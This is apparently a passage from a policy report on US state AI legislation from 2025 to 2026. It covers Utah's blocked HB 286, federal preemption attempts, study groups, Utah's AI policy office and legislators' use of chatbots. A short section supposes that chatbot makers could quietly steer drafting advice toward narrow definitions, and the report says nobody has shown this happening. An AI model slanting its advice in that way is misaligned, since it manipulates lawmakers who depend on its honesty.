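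Deterrence is harder to measure than election results because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. By late June, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races. A state legislator whose campaigns cost tens of thousands of dollars could not match even a small part of that, and may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. The threat is probably greater for legislators who want to run for Congress, because super PACs usually spend their money on congressional races.

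### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, had been a Google executive, according to PYMNTS. That experience was unusual in the legislature, whose members have no personal staff. His 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required developers of the most capable models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. Like California's SB 53, it applied only above a high computing threshold and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

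On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Senate Majority Leader Cullimore a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the letter three days later. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials had also urged Fiefia several times to drop the bill and told him that no change would be enough.

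Other Republicans resisted the pressure on Utah. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported from a governors' meeting in Washington that Governor Spencer Cox argued states should lead on AI policy. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited an exception in his December 2025 executive order, which said a federal standard should not override state child safety laws. Fiefia was conciliatory in public and called the bill the start of a longer conversation, according to Mintz (2026).

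During the floor debate, Fiefia told the House that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to kill himself. Casey Snider, who had succeeded Moss as majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House never took a final vote.

The White House letter probably stopped the bill, since a unanimous committee vote usually leads to a floor vote. But other AI bills failed in the same session without any comparable public letter. HB 438, on companion chatbot safety, passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. It was one of four AI bills that did not pass.

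More staff would not have saved HB 286, because the bill borrowed a workable design, its sponsor, Fiefia, knew the industry, and the White House had refused to discuss amendments. Fiefia was also easy to stop because, as a first-term member, he couldn't overrule the majority leader, who controls the floor. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects Republicans to keep proposing AI rules, but in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* he wondered whether the people at the "choke points" would "get intimidated".

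### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A sponsor may spend three sessions on a bill, only for Congress to override it. The table lists the main attempts to do this since 2025, along with the executive order aimed at a similar result without Congress.

| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Clause in the House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing them | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
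| Late 2025 | Attempt to use the annual defense bill | Override | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits against states; threat to some broadband funds | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for one national standard to replace them | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | House draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Three-year ban on laws about developing AI models | Not enacted |
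| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override, with new federal duties on developers | Not enacted |

The working group that Maroney had started for drafting laws also helped its members defend them. In May 2025 members prepared an open letter against the ten-year ban, and Hester approached Republicans who had signed the group's earlier letter, including Capriglione, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Maldonado told Privacy Daily that the ban looked like part of a concerted industry effort to stop state bills. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota supported it because he thought a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be bad for interstate commerce. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on July 1 was a clear win for the states, though many senators may have opposed only that clause and not all federal overrides of state law.

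The administration's main argument against state AI laws is still that they form a "patchwork". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that only Congress could give innovators certainty, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) found that only 12 states enacted laws from 2023 to 2025 that put specific duties on developers or on companies that use AI. Hayden doesn't oppose every federal override, but argues that technology lobbyists have sought the broadest one possible. He thinks earlier versions would probably have canceled state social media laws too.

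The 2026 federal drafts offer more in return for limiting state laws than the 2025 ban did. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would almost certainly suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it would probably spare most of Colorado's law on automated decisions and Connecticut's hiring rules, which mainly concern how companies use AI. The Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on developers and letting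 the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, so state laws remained enforceable unless a court blocked them. A sponsor still has to persuade colleagues to spend time on a bill that might last two years. Priestley told a panel of young legislators that the whole country loses when states are "scared into not being those laboratories".

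The evidence on whether sponsors have been scared off is mixed. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the executive order. But Brennen's mid-year count of states that had enacted AI laws fell by ten from 2025 to 2026. Four state legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, which explains at most four of the ten. Shorter sessions in even-numbered years may explain some of the others, and federal pressure on Republican legislatures is a plausible cause of the rest.

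### When turnover helps

Departures can also help AI legislation by removing members who block bills and making room for people who understand the technology. Bores, a former computer engineer, won an Assembly seat that the previous member had given up. With lower turnover, New York might have had no RAISE Act.

In Utah's Republican primaries in June 2026, Fiefia beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, and Senate President Stuart Adams lost to an attorney, Stephanie Hollist. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) attributes Adams's defeat partly to anger over data centers. The White House's opposition clearly didn't ruin Fiefia with Republican voters. But according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed national discontent over gas prices, food and housing, and mentioned the dozens of incumbents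 who had recently lost primaries in Republican states. Fiefia's AI bill may therefore have had little to do with his victory.

HB 438 fell three votes short in the Senate, so two new senators might not be enough to change the outcome. Even if McCay and Adams both opposed the bill and their successors both supported it, it would still fail by one vote. Adams's defeat could matter more, because a Senate president has a large say in which bills reach the floor.

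Elections can also strengthen a sponsor who stays. On election night in November 2026, Connecticut Democrats expected to hold at least 30 of the 36 Senate seats and 111 of the 151 House seats (Pazniokas, 2026, *Blue wave crashes over CT General Assembly*). Overriding a veto takes 101 House votes. Democrats seldom override a governor of their own party, but a larger majority would make a veto threat like the one that stopped Maroney's 2024 bill less convincing.

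Turnover also removes technical knowledge from legislatures. Bores and Capriglione are leaving theirs in the same round of departures that may bring Fiefia to the Utah Senate. Newcomers start without a committee chair or allies in the leadership, so someone like Fiefia may understand a bill better than any colleague and still not get a vote on it. He told Bloomberg Government that he wasn't discouraged. If he reaches the Senate and tries again in 2027, he will have the easier job of persuading a chamber that nearly passed a chatbot law, but he will need a new ally to carry the bill in the House.

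## Study groups, expert offices and AI drafting as substitutes for staff, 2023 to 2026

Few states are hiring permanent staff to retain knowledge that would otherwise leave with departing legislators. Many have instead looked for expertise in temporary committees, agencies, software, and organizations that serve many legislatures at once. Whether these can replace staff depends on who pays for them, whether they outlast the legislators who wanted them, and whether they improve the laws.

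### Study groups in 31 states

Legislators often respond to AI by proposing to study it. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the ACLU and Brown University, examined 1,804 AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 came from the states and Washington, D.C., and the rest from Congress. Roughly 30 percent focused on creating task forces.

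In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for study groups by running up to 64 search queries for each state, stopping when they found one. They found groups in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The count is generous because it includes a governor's executive order in California and an existing legislative committee on science and telecommunications in New Mexico.

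The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, and did the same for risks. On government services, the 18 reports together earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. On health, they earned 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. None of the reports mentioned any risk to agriculture.

The researchers also compared the reports with a catalog of risks drawn from 65 research documents. Half of the reports discussed systems that work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17 percent of the documents. About one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the documents. No report mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals.

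The researchers acknowledge that part of this difference comes from their method, because the documents in the catalog were all written to classify AI risks. One researcher also works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had wanted a stricter AI act in Colorado. Even so, a legislator who wanted to write a frontier AI law would have found little help in these reports. In California, that help came from the experts Governor Newsom appointed after his veto.

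Many of the recommendations were too vague to turn into a bill. Georgia's group urged the legislature to keep updating state law without naming any law, and Arkansas's group proposed "legal protections against misuse of AI". Oregon's task force had the narrower job of examining definitions that legislators might use. That may have been more useful, since loose definitions have caused trouble in several AI laws.

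Legislatures did not always follow more specific advice. Connecticut's group suggested an AI academy for citizens, and the legislature funded one in 2025. Texas's advisory council proposed compulsory risk assessments for high-risk AI in government and business, but the act Capriglione got through in 2025 does not require them. Colorado's task force advised legislators to define "consequential decisions" more precisely, but they failed to amend the act that year. Its eventual replacement came from the governor's working group, which wrote a complete bill and so did more of the work of legislative staff than the task force had.

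Study groups cost the state little, partly because other employers pay many of the experts. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups, although the group's report said the state should prioritize underserved communities. Many of the companies involved will later lobby on the bills. Difficulty choosing members can also keep a group from forming. In Kansas, Representative Nick Hoheisel, a Republican, said that his 2026 bill for an AI task force would not advance because legislators needed more time to decide who would sit on it, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026).

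There is little evidence that study groups improve laws. Migineishvili and colleagues appear to misread Parinandi and colleagues' study of AI bills when they cite it as showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The study's result on committees concerned how legislators voted on bills that their own committees had handled. A state that creates a study group is also likely to have legislators who already care about AI, so any link between study groups and better laws could be due to that interest.

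A report remains available after its authors leave, but its advice quickly becomes outdated. Vermont's task force advised against new AI regulations in 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

### Utah's office inside an agency

A 2024 Utah act sponsored by Kirk Cullimore and Jefferson Moss created a permanent expert office, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in the state's Department of Commerce. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office studies how people use AI, recommends changes to the law, and runs a sandbox in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. It must report its findings and any recommended legislation to the Business and Labor Interim Committee by November 30 each year.

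Its first subject was mental health. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes a survey of licensed professionals in which about 5 percent of therapists reported that AI had harmed clients. The office then proposed three measures:

- a ban on selling users' data, limits on advertising, and clear disclosure of what an app can do;
- rules under which licensed therapists could use AI while remaining responsible for care;
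- legal protection for developers who follow clinical best practices, keep humans in charge until a product has proved safe, and pay for an outside audit.

Within months, the legislature passed HB 452, which limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office says the law also gave companies a defined way to offer these chatbots.

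This is the clearest case of a substitute doing what a good research staff would do. The office collected evidence, separated apps that offer general support from those that imitate licensed therapy, and gave members specific options. Illinois, which has a far larger legislative staff, passed its broadly worded restriction on AI therapy the same year. Because the two states wanted different things, the comparison is stronger evidence of how carefully each defined the problem than of which law is better.

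Whether the office can outlast its champions is less certain. The table lists the laws that it says it has supported.

| Law | Subject | House sponsor | Senate sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 149, 2024 | The office itself; disclosure of AI | Moss | Cullimore |
| HB 452, 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Moss | Cullimore |
| SB 226, 2025 | Disclosure in consumer transactions | Moss | Cullimore |
| HB 276, 2026 | Deepfakes and the origin of digital content | Ariel Defay | Cullimore |
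| HB 408, 2026 | Moving personal data between social media platforms | Doug Fiefia | Michael McKell |

Moss left the House in 2025, and other members took over as House sponsors the next year. A 2026 bill to change the office's duties and its sandbox had a new House sponsor, and the Utah Legislature recorded that the bill appropriated no money. The state still had some access to Moss's knowledge. As head of the governor's economic office, Moss briefed the Business and Labor Interim Committee on a different sandbox in September 2025, according to minutes from the Utah Legislature (2025). Cullimore, who sponsored four of the five laws, is still in office, and Cullimore's departure will be a harder test of how much the state's AI laws depend on individual champions.

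The sandbox gives the office evidence that a study group can't get. The office, the company and the agency that regulates the industry must all sign an agreement to suspend a rule. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, and the company must report every month.

One pilot lets software from the company Doctronic refill existing prescriptions, with a physician reviewing each refill at first. The original agreement let the company move toward lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so refills of a common drug could have led to lighter review of a rarely prescribed one. The office changed this to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. The state's Medical Board had raised concerns about how the office supervised the prescribing pilots, which suggests that having a second expert body was useful.

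The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the office signs agreements with companies, audits them, and then advises legislators on what the pilots showed. Notes to its 2024 report describe it as "a trusted partner of private industry". Most of the evidence for its influence comes from the office itself. It has had outside help, including a yearlong partnership with the non-profit Aspen Institute on the state's own use of AI, according to StateScoop's *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance*.

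An expert office also can't give a bill political support. Utah had one in 2026, but Fiefia's frontier AI bill still died after the White House objected.

### Fellows and staff that states share

Science fellowships, which California and Missouri have, bring researchers into the legislature. A fellow trained in machine learning could ask whether an audit requirement is possible before a sponsor commits to it. But the state loses what the fellow learns unless somebody hires them afterward. In Connecticut, a fellow who stayed for one year would have seen only one of Maroney's three attempts and missed the negotiations behind the next.

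NCSL is a more durable source of help because it has a permanent staff and serves every legislature. Chelsea Canada (2025) briefed a Vermont House committee on its behalf in May 2025. The briefing, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use*, lists research, training, and contact with experts and other states among NCSL's services. These services are valuable in Vermont, where members have no personal staff. Larger offices also use NCSL. Colorado's legislative researchers relied on its data to count 247 bills on AI and health in at least 41 states.

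NCSL can tell legislators what other states have done, but they still need someone to judge whether a particular clause will work. NCSL also lobbies Congress on behalf of the states, so legislators can expect it to defend state authority when the subject is a federal override.

### Checking definitions by computer

Pham and colleagues tested whether software could do some of the reading by using it to compare the wording of their 1,804 bills with two model bills, one from Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Bills resembling Workday's were much less common in 2025 than in 2024, while a handful each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's. A legislative aide could use this method to learn within minutes where a lobbyist's draft came from.

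Their second method checks for faults within a single bill. The software treats each defined term as a point and draws an arrow from it to every other defined term that its definition uses. If following the arrows from a term leads back to that term, the definitions are circular.

A hypothetical bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses a "covered system", a covered system as one that makes "consequential decisions", and a consequential decision as one that a deployer makes about a person's job or home. These definitions are circular, so a company could argue that it isn't a deployer because its software isn't a covered system, and that its software isn't a covered system because the company isn't a deployer. A drafter can fix this by defining a consequential decision without mentioning the deployer.

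In the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, Pham and colleagues found three definitions that refer to one another in a circle. The bill closely follows the Lawyers' Committee's model, so the ACLU team had found a weakness in text from a group with similar aims. They note that some circular definitions need only a small clarification, while others may open a loophole. They also count how many other terms each definition relies on, so a busy aide can see where to start reading.

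These checks would catch only some of the errors that have caused problems in state AI laws. A program that follows cross-references should catch the reference to a missing paragraph in California's AB 1018. It would probably miss the undefined "violation" in the Illinois biometric law. It would probably also miss the useless exclusions in Colorado's 2024 act, because nothing in them was circular.

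The method also depends on legislatures publishing bills in a form that computers can read reliably. Pham and colleagues had to remove line numbers and other extraneous material from the texts, and they ask states to adopt a standard format. States may be slow to do so. Kansas, for example, has spent years on a delayed replacement for its bill-tracking system.

### Chatbots and the smallest staffs

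Legislative offices began using AI before they had specialized tools. *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session* (Hoff 2025) reports that in 2024, 20 percent of the legislative staff who answered an NCSL survey said they used AI at work, and another 42 percent said their offices were considering it. A year later, 44 percent used it, according to Pluribus News (2025). The newsletter *A State of the Art Welcome* reports that the number of legislatures with a formal AI policy stayed flat, and quotes NCSL's Will Clark as saying that the true share of users is probably higher.

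South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country, according to John McCullough, who runs its Legislative Research Council. In *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026), several members describe using chatbots for work that an aide might do elsewhere. Amber Hulse, a senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague write amendments. Representative Kent Roe runs all his drafts through xAI's chatbot, Grok.

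In Vermont, Monique Priestley used AI while studying how states protect the personal data they hold. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, she found California's law, asked EFF for advice, and then developed her own bill. Priestley already knew the subject and checked the results with other people, so her case is a good example of how a chatbot can help a champion do more, but weaker evidence that it can replace expertise.

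Examples of chatbots inventing laws and cases are easy to find. When McCullough asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative question, it cited a South Dakota law that doesn't exist. After he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, which doesn't have it either. Hoheisel in Kansas has received invented case law. Roe guards against mistakes by asking the same question ten times and trusting an answer that comes back nine times. But this tests only whether the chatbot is consistent, and a chatbot trained on an outdated statute could repeat it ten times. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a member with no legal training will still have trouble spotting those that remain.

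The larger problem is that AI drafting can shift work from members to the shared drafting office. In Congress, the lawyers who draft House bills say that fixing an AI-written bill takes longer than drafting one themselves (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). A member who produces a draft in ten minutes may create a day's work for the office. In South Dakota, every bill must pass through McCullough's small team before it reaches the session's list. If chatbots lead members to request more and longer bills, the team becomes a bottleneck, and each bill gets less of the review that members rely on to catch errors.

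Members also have less time to read bills. In February 2026 the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat, told KMUW that colleagues used chatbots because they had "no other choice". Chatbot summaries may help members keep up, but they also make it easier for leaders to maintain that pace. Altaf Uddin, the legislature's chief information technology officer, doesn't want AI to draft bills or amendments, because adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a law means.

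Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, are more hopeful and expect AI to help legislators write more intricate statutes, which would give them more control over the executive branch. A part-time legislature could then settle details that it now leaves to an agency, as Nevada left the details of its driverless car rules. But only the legislature could then update those details.

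No published comparison settles how much AI helps. In George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026), researchers used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze a federal defense procurement bill and suggest improvements, and found the results promising, including detailed notes on the bill. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a more direct test, in which trained people and AI systems would separately look for errors in the same draft bills. A legislature could run this test cheaply on old bills whose faults courts have already exposed, provided the AI systems' training data did not cover those cases.

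### Influence that nobody can see

Virginia's David Marsden knew that his privacy bill came from Amazon's lobbyist, but a legislator who asks a chatbot to define "high-risk AI" may get text close to a company's model bill without any sign of its origin. If legislators in twenty states ask similar questions, they may also get similar answers, and a later researcher could mistake the similarity for states copying one another.

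Companies that make chatbots have a stake in AI laws too. xAI, whose chatbot is used to refine bills in South Dakota, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. Nobody has shown that a company has steered its chatbot's advice on legislation, and Priestley, who worries about it, was surprised that chatbots gave her evidence of AI's risks when she asked. But subtle steering would be hard to detect, because a slightly too narrow definition looks like an ordinary drafting choice. Members could reduce the risk by comparing answers from competing companies' models, but that would not help if the companies all preferred the same narrow definition.

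Priestley also worries that lobbyists could bring AI-written amendments straight to a committee chair, bypassing the legislature's lawyers, though she knew of no case. The company that supplied Iowa's House staff with bill-analysis software in 2025 also sells to lobbyists and trade associations. Its cofounder said the tool saved staff significant time, and both party caucuses declined to comment.

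### California's proposed limit

Maggie Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported that the amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval. Krell told NPR that the measure would not ban AI drafting outright and that members could still use AI for research, summaries and comparisons. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it.

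Krell did not explain who would decide this or how. Ryan Calo, now a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule must be precise about what it forbids and to whom it applies. Without that precision, the amendment would do badly on the first check for a competent law. The amendment could also give opponents of any statute a new way to attack it. A company that wanted to overturn SB 53 might ask a court to examine how the law's drafters had used chatbots, even if members had read and debated every clause.

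Calo and Coglianese both fear that legislators who rely on AI will lose the habit of thinking through problems themselves. That concern is reasonable, especially for new members who have never negotiated a bill. But Coglianese also pointed out that people have biases and limitations too, and legislators already depend on staff and lobbyists for much of their text. As Krell describes the amendment, a member could still introduce a lobbyist's bill without reading it, as long as a person wrote it.
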